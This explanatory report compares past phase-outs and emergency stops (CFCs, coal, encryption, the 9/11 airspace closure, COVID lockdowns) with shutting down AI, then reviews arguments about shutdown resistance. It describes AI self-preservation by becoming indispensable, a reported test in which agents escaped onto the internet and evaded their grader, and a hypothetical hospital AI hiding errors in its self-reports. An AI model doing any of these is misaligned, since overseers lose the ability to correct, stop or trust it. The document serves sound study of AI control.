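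The first version of the Montreal Protocol required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs over about a decade. That gave chemical companies a guaranteed market for replacements, and governments tightened the limits as replacements appeared. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010, 22 and 36 years after the first warning in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer.

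In 1992, the treaty's members agreed on a test for *essential uses*, which could continue after the general ban. A use had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and have no technically and economically feasible alternative. Governments applied for specific quantities for specific years, and a panel of experts reviewed the applications. The best-known exemption, for asthma inhalers that used CFCs to propel the medicine, kept patients supplied while drug companies developed and tested new inhalers. When the United States ended sales of CFC inhalers for the common asthma drug albuterol at the end of 2008, patients lost cheap generic versions and had to pay more for patented ones.

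Poorer countries had done little to damage the ozone layer and did not want to pay for fixing it. In 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol created a Multilateral Fund through which rich countries cover the extra cost of changing factories and equipment. It has since provided more than $4 billion. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, which made staying out less attractive.

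A similar test could decide which AI systems keep running during a shutdown. The imaginary hospital group might get an exemption for checking prescriptions, because its pharmacists could not keep up without the AI, but not for sorting waiting lists, because clerks can do most of that work. The exemption would expire after a few months unless the group reapplied, so managers would have a reason to hire pharmacists in the meantime.

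The comparison has a serious weakness. CFCs did damage roughly in proportion to their quantity, so the small exemption for asthma inhalers allowed only a little harm. But if a misaligned AI system could do great damage from a single hospital's computers, switching it off everywhere else might not reduce the danger much.

Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs, do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed to phase them down as well.

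### Why fossil fuels are so much harder

CFCs had a few thousand uses and a small number of manufacturers, whereas almost everything people do requires energy. Governments have known about the danger of burning fossil fuels since at least 1992, when they signed the UN climate convention. Yet fossil fuels still supplied about 80 per cent of the world's energy in 2023, down from 82 per cent in 2013, according to the International Energy Agency. Electricity has changed faster. The research group Ember found that low-carbon sources produced 40.9 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024. But steelworks, ships, lorries and most home heating still burn fuel directly.

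Gregory Unruh's *Understanding Carbon Lock-In* (2000) argues that societies are locked in to fossil fuels by more than the cost of new equipment. In his account, fossil-fuel technologies and the institutions around them developed together and now support each other. With cars, for example, mass production lowered prices, and more drivers led to more filling stations and roads. Universities trained engineers to design petrol engines. Carmakers, road builders and motorists formed associations that asked for more roads, and governments paid for them partly out of fuel taxes.

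An inventor with a cleaner engine therefore has to compete with the whole system built around the existing one. Even if the new engine is cheaper, drivers have nowhere to refuel, mechanics do not know how to repair it, and the safety rules were written for a different engine. Unruh later argued that governments would probably need outside pressure, such as a crisis or a strong public movement, before they attempted a major change.

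AI could become entrenched in the same way. Medical schools might stop teaching students to read scans without it, and insurers might charge hospitals more if no AI had checked a diagnosis. A court might treat a doctor's failure to consult an AI as negligence. Even a hospital that had kept enough radiologists would then need several other institutions to change their rules before it could return to its old methods.

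#### Emissions already on the way

A power station also commits its owner to future pollution. A coal plant that emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year will emit 200 million tonnes over 40 years. Closing it after 25 years prevents 75 million tonnes of those emissions, but the owner loses 15 years of income.

Steven Davis, Ken Caldeira and Damon Matthews (2010) estimated that the world's existing energy equipment would emit about 496 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over its remaining life. Dan Tong, Davis, Caldeira and colleagues (2019) put the figure at 658 billion, more than the 420 to 580 billion tonnes then thought to give the world an even or somewhat better chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. The two studies differ somewhat in method, and both depend on assumptions about how long equipment lasts. Still, countries had plainly kept building equipment that they would later have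 to close early, even as the evidence of harm grew stronger.

*Stranded assets* are equipment or fuel reserves that lose their value earlier than their owners expected. Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues (2022) estimated that plausible changes in climate policy could wipe out more than $1 trillion of expected profits from oil and gas production. Much of the loss would fall on private investors in rich countries, including people saving for a pension. Many people who have never thought of themselves as owners of an oil company may therefore oppose a phase-out.

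#### Opposition and compensation

Suppose that closing a country's coal mines would benefit each of its 80 million people by €10 a year and cost each of 20,000 miners €30,000 a year. The public would gain €800 million a year and the miners would lose €600 million, so the country would be better off. But hardly anyone would demonstrate to gain €10 a year, while the miners would have a strong reason to protest because they could lose their homes.

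Companies have fought phase-outs too. Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared forecasts made by Exxon's scientists from the late 1970s on with later temperatures and found most of them accurate. Yet the company spent years publicly emphasising doubts about the science. Companies had done the same with lead. When the firms that profit from a product also employ many of the experts on its harms, regulators may get the evidence late.

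Germany tried to negotiate with its coal industry's supporters instead of simply outvoting them. In 2018, the government appointed a commission of employers, unions, environmental groups, scientists and representatives of mining regions. It recommended ending coal power by 2038 at the latest, and only one voting member opposed the report. The law that followed in July 2020 set these terms:

- The companies that burn lignite, a soft and particularly polluting coal, would receive €4.35 billion, of which RWE would get €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion.
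- Owners of hard-coal plants would bid for closure payments, with the government favouring those who asked for least.
- Mining regions would receive up to €40 billion for new industries, research and transport.
- Older workers who lost their jobs would receive payments until they could retire.

The regional money was about nine times the payment to lignite companies. Critics objected that the companies were still getting too much, because rising carbon prices would soon have made many of their plants unprofitable. The European Commission investigated whether the payments were excessive and approved RWE's in December 2023. Such compensation can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to end. If AI companies expected governments to pay for a shutdown, they would have less reason to keep their customers' dependence low.

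When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany brought some coal plants back from reserve. In the same year, RWE agreed to stop burning coal by 2030, eight years ahead of the legal deadline. The reserve plants cost money to maintain, but they allowed the government to go ahead with closures without risking the country's electricity supply if its forecasts were wrong.

Britain phased out coal faster, going from about 40 per cent of its electricity in 2012 to none when its last coal power station closed on 30 September 2024. It had largely closed its coal mines decades before, and it already had many gas power stations that could run for more hours when a carbon tax made coal expensive. Its fast exit therefore owed a good deal to substitutes built for other reasons.

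### The replacement of encryption

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never communicated agree on a secret key, and lets anyone check a digital signature. Websites, banks and software updates rely on it. Its security depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time, but a powerful enough quantum computer could solve the most widely used ones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore ran a ten-year process to choose replacements, known as *post-quantum* cryptography. The main standards have been ready for immediate use since August 2024, according to *NIST Releases Post-Quantum Encryption Standards* (2024).

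On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. Both had planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards several years from now, but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

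Cryptographers had prepared the replacements because they feared quantum computers, but the work protected against a different danger that arrived first. Without that work, the companies would have discovered a fault in an essential technology years before anyone could agree on a replacement. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), had already argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was changing its cryptography anyway.

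Switching to a substitute can take some users years, even when the substitute is ready. Vought's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a White House memorandum, sets the timetable for US federal agencies. They must protect the exchange of keys in their most important systems by the end of 2030, change the digital signatures in those systems in 2031 and finish the remaining systems by 2035. Some old systems would be too difficult or costly to convert, so agencies will have to replace or retire them.

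Many agencies have not yet worked out where they use the old cryptography. *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that none of 24 large agencies had fully prepared for the switch. They lacked cryptography experts, ways to list their vulnerable systems and estimates of what the work would cost. The GAO first gave officials these findings in a confidential version in September 2025, so some agencies may have improved since.

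New purchases can make the problem worse. The National Security Agency has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, new national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). A rule like this does nothing about old equipment, but it stops the amount that needs replacing from growing, which governments failed to do with coal plants.

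The switch to post-quantum cryptography has met little apparent opposition of the kind that slowed other phase-outs. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies supported a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Few companies depend on one particular algorithm for their income, and a supplier can sell the same cloud service with either kind of encryption.

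#### When the substitute may have a fault too

Days before the announcement about existing cryptography, Anthropic published a separate attack on the mathematics behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a review by a group of cryptographers, the attack needs a quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. It matters because scaling up the standards would add less security than expected. NIST (2026) remains confident in them, but CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improved attacks in the near future.

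The group advised organisations to continue the switch, since the old systems are easier for a quantum computer to break than the new ones. It also recommended combining schemes that rely on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker who breaks one still has to break the other. NIST already has a signature standard, SLH-DSA, that relies on different mathematics from ML-DSA, although its signatures are larger and slower to produce.

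Cryptographers also recommend *agility*, which means designing systems so that engineers can change the algorithm with little disruption. Vought tells agencies to specify the algorithm in a settings file instead of building it into each program. A hospital could do the same with its AI by keeping the choice of model separate from the software that handles patient records. Engineers could then replace a suspect model by changing one setting, if they had already tested a replacement on the hospital's own scans.

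### How well the comparison fits AI

| Case | Visibility of the harm | Substitute | Who paid | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two crashes in five months | Other aircraft | Mainly Boeing and airlines | 3 days to ground after the second crash, 20 months to return in the US |
| Leaded petrol | Obvious in workers, hidden in the public | Known from the 1920s, but less profitable | Refiners and motorists, with help for poorer countries | 97 years from the New Jersey deaths to the last sale for cars |
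| CFCs | Hidden until scientists measured it | Developed as limits tightened | Manufacturers, consumers and rich countries' governments | 22 years in rich countries, 36 worldwide |
| German coal power | Gradual and well measured | Partial at first, improving | Largely taxpayers | 18 years from the law to its final deadline |
| Encryption | Known only to specialists | Standards ready since 2024 | Owners of the systems | Under way, with a US federal deadline of 2035 |

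AI shares several features that made lead and fossil fuels hard to give up. Many of its possible harms are spread across the public, while a shutdown would hit particular companies, investors and workers hard. Dependence can also grow while people investigate the harms, as the number of power stations did. Unlike mine owners, AI providers have hundreds of millions of customers who would notice a shutdown the same day. Some patients would lose much more than €10 each, so opposition would not come only from people protecting their profits.

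Replacing software should usually be much faster than replacing power stations. Coal plants last for decades, whereas the Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in roughly six months. Providers also release new models so often that customers regularly practice switching. This supports the view that dependence on any one model is manageable, but the same may not hold for AI in general. In the encryption switch, software was almost as hard to remove as machinery when it was inside old equipment and nobody had a list of where it was.

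Evidence of harm is likely to be weaker for AI. Burning a tonne of coal releases a known amount of carbon dioxide, and scientists can measure the total in the atmosphere. A misaligned system might do no visible damage for years and then a great deal in a week, and until then experts could disagree about whether anything was wrong. Governments might have no equivalent of the long temperature record that gradually weakened the case for delay, or even of the wreckage and flight recorders that investigators could examine after the first 737 MAX crash.

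Compliance with an AI phase-out would also be harder to check than compliance with the CFC ban, because copied AI models can't be detected in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and scientists later used measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the authorities there acted.

Coal companies can lobby against a phase-out, but Perez argues that a sufficiently capable AI system could itself act strategically against attempts to stop it. He describes a test in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out onto the open internet and tried to evade the automated program that was grading them. As far as investigators reported, the agents were not trying to prevent a shutdown, but a system that interferes with its own grades can damage the evidence people need to decide whether to shut it down.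 Atmospheric scientists measured CFCs with instruments that the chemical companies did not control, whereas the hospital group has been relying on error reports that its AI system writes about itself.

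## When have governments stopped an essential activity all at once?

Societies took decades to give up leaded petrol and CFCs, but a government that feared an AI system was about to do serious damage might have only hours to shut it down. Two emergencies show how a fast stop can work. The United States grounded all civilian aircraft on 11 September 2001, and in early 2020 governments around the world closed workplaces and schools to slow the spread of COVID-19. Both stops went much further than the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, when airlines could still fly other planes. People largely obeyed in both cases, partly because flights and most office work can pause without immediate disaster, which may not be true of everything AI runs.

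### Clearing the skies in 2001

Hijackers flew airliners into the two towers of the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03 am. The FAA's own chronology shows that it then restricted flights in steps:

- 9:04: The Boston control centre stopped all departures in its area.
- 9:06: The FAA stopped flights in the Northeast from taking off if they would enter New York's airspace.
- 9:08: It extended that ban to the whole country.
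- 9:25: It banned all civilian takeoffs, whatever their destination.
- 9:45: It ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. More than 4,500 were in the air.
- 12:15 pm: No commercial or private flights remained over the 48 contiguous states.

Air traffic stopped quickly largely because the people who ran the system did not wait for permission. The order to land came from Ben Sliney, who was on his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's command centre in Virginia, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks. A manager at the centre had earlier asked FAA headquarters whether to halt takeoffs nationwide, and the centre gave that order itself while executives were still discussing it. Officials were less decisive about requesting fighter jets to intercept United 93, the fourth hijacked plane. When the command centre raised the question at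 9:49, headquarters replied that everybody had just left the room. Headquarters never requested the jets.

Sliney had little information. FAA managers knew that two airliners had hit the towers and that a third was missing, and some knew that a hijacker had said "we have some planes". He gave the order after news reports that a plane had struck the Pentagon. Some reports that morning were false, including one that American Airlines Flight 11 was heading for Washington when it had already hit the north tower. When Sliney gave the order, United 93 was the only hijacked plane still flying, and it crashed at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. The order may therefore not have prevented any attack. It was still reasonable, because landing thousands of planes that posed no threat did far less harm than another attack could have.

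Before 2001, the United States had a plan called SCATANA for grounding civilian aircraft in wartime. Military exercises in 1960, 1961 and 1962 had also grounded them for five to 12 hours, according to *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001), an article in the aviation trade magazine AIN. A follow-up AIN article reported that the FAA's actions in 2001 closely resembled the plan, but that FAA officials probably did not know about it. Their improvisation worked because they were asking pilots and controllers to do something they did every day.

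Most flights continued to the first suitable airport, which was usually their destination. Gates at large airports filled within minutes, and planes queued on the taxiways. Some flights over the Atlantic turned back, but others did not have enough fuel to do so. About 235 international flights landed in Canada, according to *Closure of the North American Airspace, September 11, 2001*. Medical, military, police and firefighting flights could still operate. AIN puts the last airliner's landing at 2:07 pm, almost two hours later than the FAA does.

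### Reopening and paying the airlines

The full closure lasted about two days. On 12 September, Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta let diverted planes finish their journeys. He reopened the airspace at 11 am the next day, but each airport first had to search its terminals and meet new security rules, according to *Transportation Dept. Press Release on Air Travel* (2001).

The reopening was more confused than the closure. Within hours, the FAA suspended flights to New York again (McAlary, 2001, *U-S Aviation Reopened*). It let crop-dusting planes fly on 14 September, grounded them two days later for fear of a chemical attack, and cleared them again on 18 September. A week after the attacks, only 60 per cent of commercial flights had returned. Washington's Reagan National Airport stayed closed until 4 October.

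Congress passed a rescue law eleven days after the attacks (Lewinsohn, *Bailing Out Congress*, 2005). It offered airlines $5 billion in direct payments and $10 billion in loan guarantees. Each airline would receive its allowable losses or a share of the fund based on its size, whichever was less. By August 2003, the government had paid out $4.6 billion, and the major airlines had recovered about 73 per cent of the losses they claimed (GAO, *Aviation Assistance*, 2003).

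The closure itself caused less than half of those losses. The airlines' trade association estimated that the halt cost the major carriers $1.36 billion, according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, whereas they claimed $5.6 billion for the attacks as a whole. Passengers were afraid to fly, and the major airlines' annual bill for insurance against war and terrorism rose from about $12 million to more than $700 million. Losses from an AI shutdown could also continue long after the system returned if customers no longer trusted it.

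Officials later made it easier to order a partial stop. An officer at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, called the response under the old plan "basically all or nothing" (Braymen, 2007, *NORAD, FAA, TSA update emergency preparedness plan*). The new plan lets commanders restrict flights in phases, ranks flights in eight levels of priority and requires a test at least once a year (Department of Defense, 2006, *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)*).

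### Closing workplaces in 2020

Governments imposed lockdowns within days or weeks of deciding that milder measures would not be enough. Italy told its whole population to stay at home from 10 March 2020. On 16 March, Britain advised people to avoid social contact, and a week later it ordered them to stay at home. India gave more than 1.3 billion people four hours' notice on 24 March, which left many migrant workers stranded far from home without wages. By early April, about half of the world's people were under some kind of stay-at-home order.

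The UK economy produced about a quarter less in April 2020 than in February. The lockdown caused only part of that fall, because many people would have stayed at home anyway. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson compared neighbouring American areas with different rules and found that legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of a 60 per cent fall in visits to businesses.

Much of the economy kept running because governments exempted essential work and many other people could work remotely. In Britain, supermarkets, pharmacies, banks and hospitals stayed open, and schools took in the children of key workers. Nearly half of British workers did some work from home in April.

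Three days before the British lockdown, the government promised to pay 80 per cent of the wages of employees whose firms had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. The scheme eventually supported 11.7 million jobs and cost about £70 billion. It made restarting easier, because firms did not have to find and train new staff. In the United States, Congress gave airlines and related contractors $32 billion to keep paying their workers, according to the Congressional Budget Office (2026).

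Britain acted too late, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. Modelling suggests that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, a reduction of 48 per cent according to the inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. The inquiry also found that milder restrictions, imposed sooner, might have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary. COVID-19 deaths came weeks after the infections that caused them, so the outbreak was much larger by the time the evidence was obvious.

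None of the UK's four governments had a plan for ending the lockdown when they began it. England lifted most restrictions on 4 July despite advice that this was high-risk, and locked down again on 5 November.

### How many deaths did lockdowns prevent?

Estimates of how many deaths lockdowns and other COVID-19 restrictions prevented range from almost none to millions. Seth Flaxman and colleagues (2020) estimated that the restrictions prevented 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke (2022) combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths in Europe and the United States by 0.2 per cent, a figure they later raised to about 3 per cent. *Are Lockdowns Effective in Managing Pandemics?*, a sceptical review, endorses their conclusion and criticises Flaxman's team for comparing real events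 with the forecasts of an untested model.

The estimates differ so much partly because they compare lockdowns with different alternatives. Flaxman's model assumes that people would have behaved normally without restrictions, so its estimate includes lives saved by precautions that many people would have taken anyway. Herby and colleagues compare lockdowns with milder policies, so they leave out the lives that milder policies saved. Their approach can also make lockdowns look ineffective if governments imposed the strictest rules where outbreaks were worst. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022) point out in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality* that most countries introduced their restrictions at about the same time, which makes the effects of those restrictions in the first wave hard to measure.

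Other studies fall between these extremes. *The unseen toll* (Ege, Mellace and Menon, 2023) compared Sweden, which did not impose a mandatory lockdown, with a weighted combination of countries that did. It found that a lockdown could have prevented up to about 4,411 of Sweden's 46,554 deaths from all causes between late February and September 2020. Sceptics point out that Sweden's excess deaths over the whole pandemic were among the lowest in Europe, so a lockdown might only have delayed some of those deaths.

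Stokes, Turner and colleagues (2022) studied 130 countries in *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality*. According to the sceptical review's summary, they found that closing schools and workplaces early led to about 1.5 fewer deaths a day per million people. In a country of 67 million, that would be about 10,000 fewer deaths over 100 days.

Lockdowns probably saved many lives before vaccines arrived, though far fewer than estimates suggest when they assume people would otherwise have behaved normally. Officials who shut down an AI system could face a similar argument for years. If the shutdown prevented a disaster, critics could say the disaster would never have happened anyway.

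### What made the stops possible

Television showed the 2001 attacks live and, by March 2020, overwhelmed Italian hospitals, so people could see why they had to stop. Evidence that an AI system is misaligned might be less persuasive. At the imaginary hospital group, the main evidence is an auditor's finding that some errors are missing from a weekly report.

The FAA could also reach nearly every airliner with a single order, relayed by its controllers. It had less control over small private planes. Officials acknowledged they would struggle to prevent takeoffs from airfields without control towers, and two fighter jets escorted one Cessna to the ground the next day. Governments would have a similar problem with copies of AI models on personal computers.

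Britain's "Stay at Home" message was clear and most people followed it, but it also discouraged some from seeking medical help. Similarly, if a government simply told hospitals to stop using AI, staff might switch off safe equipment because they were unsure what the order covered.

When the FAA grounded the airlines in September 2001, they complied without any promise of compensation. Compensation mattered more during the 2020 lockdowns, because most people cannot stay at home for months without wages. A government could probably order a two-day AI shutdown without a compensation scheme, but a six-month shutdown would be much harder to sustain without one.

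People also expected both stops to end. On the evening of the attacks, Mineta (2001) promised in *Statement of Secretary of Transportation Norman Y. Mineta* to restore service as soon as possible. Airports then had to complete a security checklist before they could reopen. Investigators would need a similar test before restarting a suspect AI system, but a system that hid its errors might pass the test while still dangerous.

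### Planes can land, but some AI systems cannot simply stop

A plane is safe once it is on the ground, and every pilot knows how to land. The FAA also banned takeoffs before it ordered planes to land, so fewer planes were in the air when the order came. A hospital could stop its scan-reading AI in the same order, by giving it no new scans and letting it finish those it had started. But an AI system that controlled a ventilator or balanced an electricity grid would have no safe time to pause, because the patient needs another breath within seconds and the grid has to match supply to demand continuously. Something else would have to take over before the AI stopped, and if the AI was misaligned, even a short handover would give it time to interfere.

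A partial stop might help investigators find the dangerous systems. The NORAD officer explained that when controllers tell planes to leave an area, those that stay are probably the ones to worry about. An AI agent that kept working after an order to stop would attract suspicion in the same way. This method would not catch a misaligned system that obeyed the order to avoid attention.

During lockdowns, people also relied on computers for activities they could no longer do in person. Employees met by video, customers ordered food online, and British firms claimed wage support through a government website. If AI systems came to run or maintain such services, shutting down those systems could remove the tools people needed to cope. But these services worked in 2020 without today's AI models, so engineers could keep many of them running if the services had not become dependent on AI since then.

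People could still go to work during an AI shutdown, which would be a large advantage over a lockdown. In 2020, hospitals had to manage with many of their staff ill or isolating at home. During an AI shutdown, a hospital group could call in every radiologist it still employed and ask retired ones to return, though some might be out of practice.

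## Could an AI make itself indispensable in order to avoid shutdown?

The hospital group has so far grown more dependent on its AI system because managers let radiologists go and the remaining staff got out of practice. A sufficiently capable AI agent might have its own reason to deepen that dependence. The argument for this worry is fairly strong, but nobody seems to have shown a real system doing it, and much the same dependence can arise without the AI planning it.

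### Why an agent might try to be needed

The argument has four steps:

1. An agent with almost any long-term goal will achieve more if it keeps running.
2. People are less likely to stop a system if stopping it would cost them more.
3. An agent can raise that cost by making people need it more.
4. An agent that is capable of doing this, and understands that people might shut it down, therefore has a reason to do it.

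In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. His example, in a 2008 talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot that wants only to play chess. (Here, an agent "wants" something if it acts as though it does.) The robot can't play chess once it is turned off, so it will try to stop anyone from turning it off. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made self-preservation part of a broader thesis, *instrumental convergence*, that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful.

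Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, treats the worry as an engineering problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that, under certain conditions, an agent patient enough to be useful will make sacrifices now to influence whether anyone presses the button later, and that a more patient agent will sacrifice more.

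If there is a 20 per cent chance at the end of each year that an agent's owners will shut it down, the agent can expect to run for five years. If it could cut that chance to 5 per cent by making itself needed, it could expect to run for 20 years. It would then achieve twice as much in total, even if it spent half its time making itself needed. An agent that cared only about this month's results would have no reason to do this.

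Thornley's examples of how an agent might resist shutdown include disabling its off switch, copying itself to new servers and blocking access to its power supply. Engineers can forbid all of these actions and watch for them. But an agent could also avoid shutdown by making itself so needed that nobody orders it to stop, even if the off switch still works and the agent would obey. Each step it takes to become needed may be a service that somebody is glad to have.

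The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because an agent can have a reason to do something and a better reason not to. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to work out what agents with randomly chosen desires would do. He found only that they lean towards certain kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance. Such an agent might prefer a secure position to an insecure one, but that is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome of building superintelligent machines.

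### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against arguments of this kind. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) concludes that each argument needs substantial extra assumptions to show that it would be hard to design a competent AI that people could still stop when it was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

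The argument from self-preservation depends on an assumption about the agent's other goals. Staying on may help with one goal, such as winning at chess, and conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing which goals it has and how much weight it gives to each. The argument also has to hold in the case where staying on would cause a catastrophe, which would ruin many of the goals an agent might have.

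Thornley's first theorem shows that an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button. One condition of the theorem is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Thorstad replies that a request to stop changes the agent's situation, because the request is evidence that something is wrong and an agent that cares about people's wishes would rather comply than disobey. He gives the example of his dog, which would prefer to eat the things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. He thinks that rescuing the argument would require showing that AI agents will be badly confused about what people want, or largely indifferent to it, even when people state it emphatically.

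Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), concerns situations that an agent never met in training. It assumes that every set of goals consistent with the agent's training is equally likely. Suppose that a very patient agent in a new situation can either shut down or move to any of nine states that it could keep returning to. For every set of goals that favours shutting down, there are nine equally likely sets that favour something else, so the chance that it shuts down is at most about one in ten. Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood, arguing that AI models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that the behaviour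 of most possible agents is a poor guide to how a particular one will behave.

Thorstad also considers the experimental evidence too thin. In the study he examines most closely, continuing the task would not have done significant harm.

### What the remedies would cost

Thorstad's other complaint is that fear of shutdown resistance has led researchers to propose remedies that make AI less useful. His main example is a proposal that *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) defends. Developers would train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, but to prefer better results among runs of the same length. If the training worked, it would address indispensability as well as cruder kinds of resistance, since an agent that didn't care how long it ran would have no reason to make itself needed in order to keep running.

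Thorstad objects that agents sometimes ought to keep going. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of this type in a simple computer game, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. Their training rewards an agent for choosing short and long games equally often. If a short game yields one coin and a long game yields 100, an ordinary agent would always choose the long game and collect 100 coins, while the trained agent would average 50.5. The trained agent gives up more coins as the long game's yield increases.

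Thornley argues that his agents would still be useful. He proves that, given some other conditions, they do as well as they can while ignoring how likely they are to run for any particular length of time. The loss of usefulness might be small in a hospital, because staff normally decide how long the AI runs and it only has to read scans well in the meantime. The loss could be larger for an agent that works unsupervised for months and has to keep itself in working order.

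In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer explores a stranger remedy: giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. Its developers would make shutdown just difficult enough that only a dangerously capable AI could achieve it, while a weaker one would do useful work instead. Conitzer points out that people might come to depend completely on such a system, which might then work out how to switch itself off. People could return to earlier models, unless the damage came too quickly or those models could now switch themselves off too.

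### A reply to Thorstad

Thorstad's dog drops its find because its owner notices and tells it to, but people who can't do without an AI system may never ask it to stop. Conitzer observes that an AI that lets people shut it down protects them only if they correctly judge when to do it and then do it, and they may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits instead.

Thorstad's definition covers this case, since it requires that an agent not try to prevent requests to shut down. But his reasons for expecting good behaviour mostly concern how an agent would respond after someone makes a request. Until then, an agent that wanted to respect people's wishes would see managers happily giving it more work. It might deepen the hospital's dependence while believing, with some justification, that everyone wanted this.

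His argument is also about catastrophes. An agent could care enough about people to avoid killing them all and still try to stay in service while hiding tumours it had missed. Thornley's broader reason for concern applies here, which is that developers create today's systems through an enormous process of automated trial and error and have little idea what goes on inside them.

Thorstad's point about competing goals still matters, though. An AI that put patients first would write a clear manual for its own replacement. The arguments therefore don't establish that an AI is likely to make itself indispensable on purpose, but it is reasonable to guard against the possibility.

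### Indispensable without meaning to be

An AI system can also become indispensable because training or the market favours systems that users can't do without, or because its maker designed it to keep customers. The AI doesn't need to have misaligned goals in either case, so Thorstad's objections don't apply.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how market competition could make AI systems hard to remove without any system planning it. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others, and AI products meet all three conditions. People are more likely to remove a system that is simple to remove than one that is tightly integrated into daily operations, and developers will then copy and extend the one that remains. Hendrycks compares this with a parasitic fluke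 that makes ants climb blades of grass, where cattle eat them. Flukes that affect ants in this way leave more offspring, though they have no plan to do so.

Products that are hard to remove can quickly come to outnumber those that are easy to remove, even if nobody prefers them for that reason. If there are 50 of each at the start, and customers drop 30 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones each year, about eight easy ones and 30 hard ones will remain after five years. Nearly four-fifths of those left will be hard to remove.

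Training can have a similar effect inside a single model. If a developer rewards a model whenever users come back the next day, training will strengthen whatever brings them back, which could include good answers or a habit of leaving jobs slightly unfinished. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related fault, in which a model values the steps toward a goal for their own sake. Suppose the hospital asks its AI to prepare staff to take over its work and then to shut itself down, and rewards it for each step of the preparation. If the AI comes to value those steps in themselves, it may go on preparing indefinitely.

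Selection can also work in people's favour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical study, finds that AI's dependence on humans can favour systems that benefit people, provided that people help those systems spread in return. The advantage weakens as AI becomes better able to maintain itself. Hospitals could apply this kind of pressure by refusing to buy any system without a tested way to stop using it, but only while they can still manage without the systems they reject.

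An AI system may be hard to give up because the company behind it designed it to retain users. The company might store a hospital's corrections in a form that only its own model can use, or give a companion chatbot a personality that makes goodbyes difficult. Users can also become attached without such design, so the strong feelings some had for GPT-4o don't show that OpenAI or the model set out to create them.

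These causes can combine. A company might train a model to keep customers, and a sufficiently capable model might then start planning how to keep them, including by methods the company would not have approved.

### What staff might notice

An AI that was making itself indispensable to the hospital group might behave in the following ways, each of which also has an innocent explanation.

| Behaviour | Innocent explanation | What would suggest intent |
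|---|---|---|
| It takes on tasks that nobody assigned or wrote down, such as merging duplicate patient records overnight | The records needed merging | It omits these tasks when managers ask for a full list of its work |
| It writes scheduling software that only it can repair | Quick fixes pile up, as they do in code by human programmers | Its code is clear except where staff or a competitor could take over |
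| It advises against rival systems and against practising without AI | The rivals may be worse, and practice costs money | Its mistakes about the alternatives nearly always favour itself |
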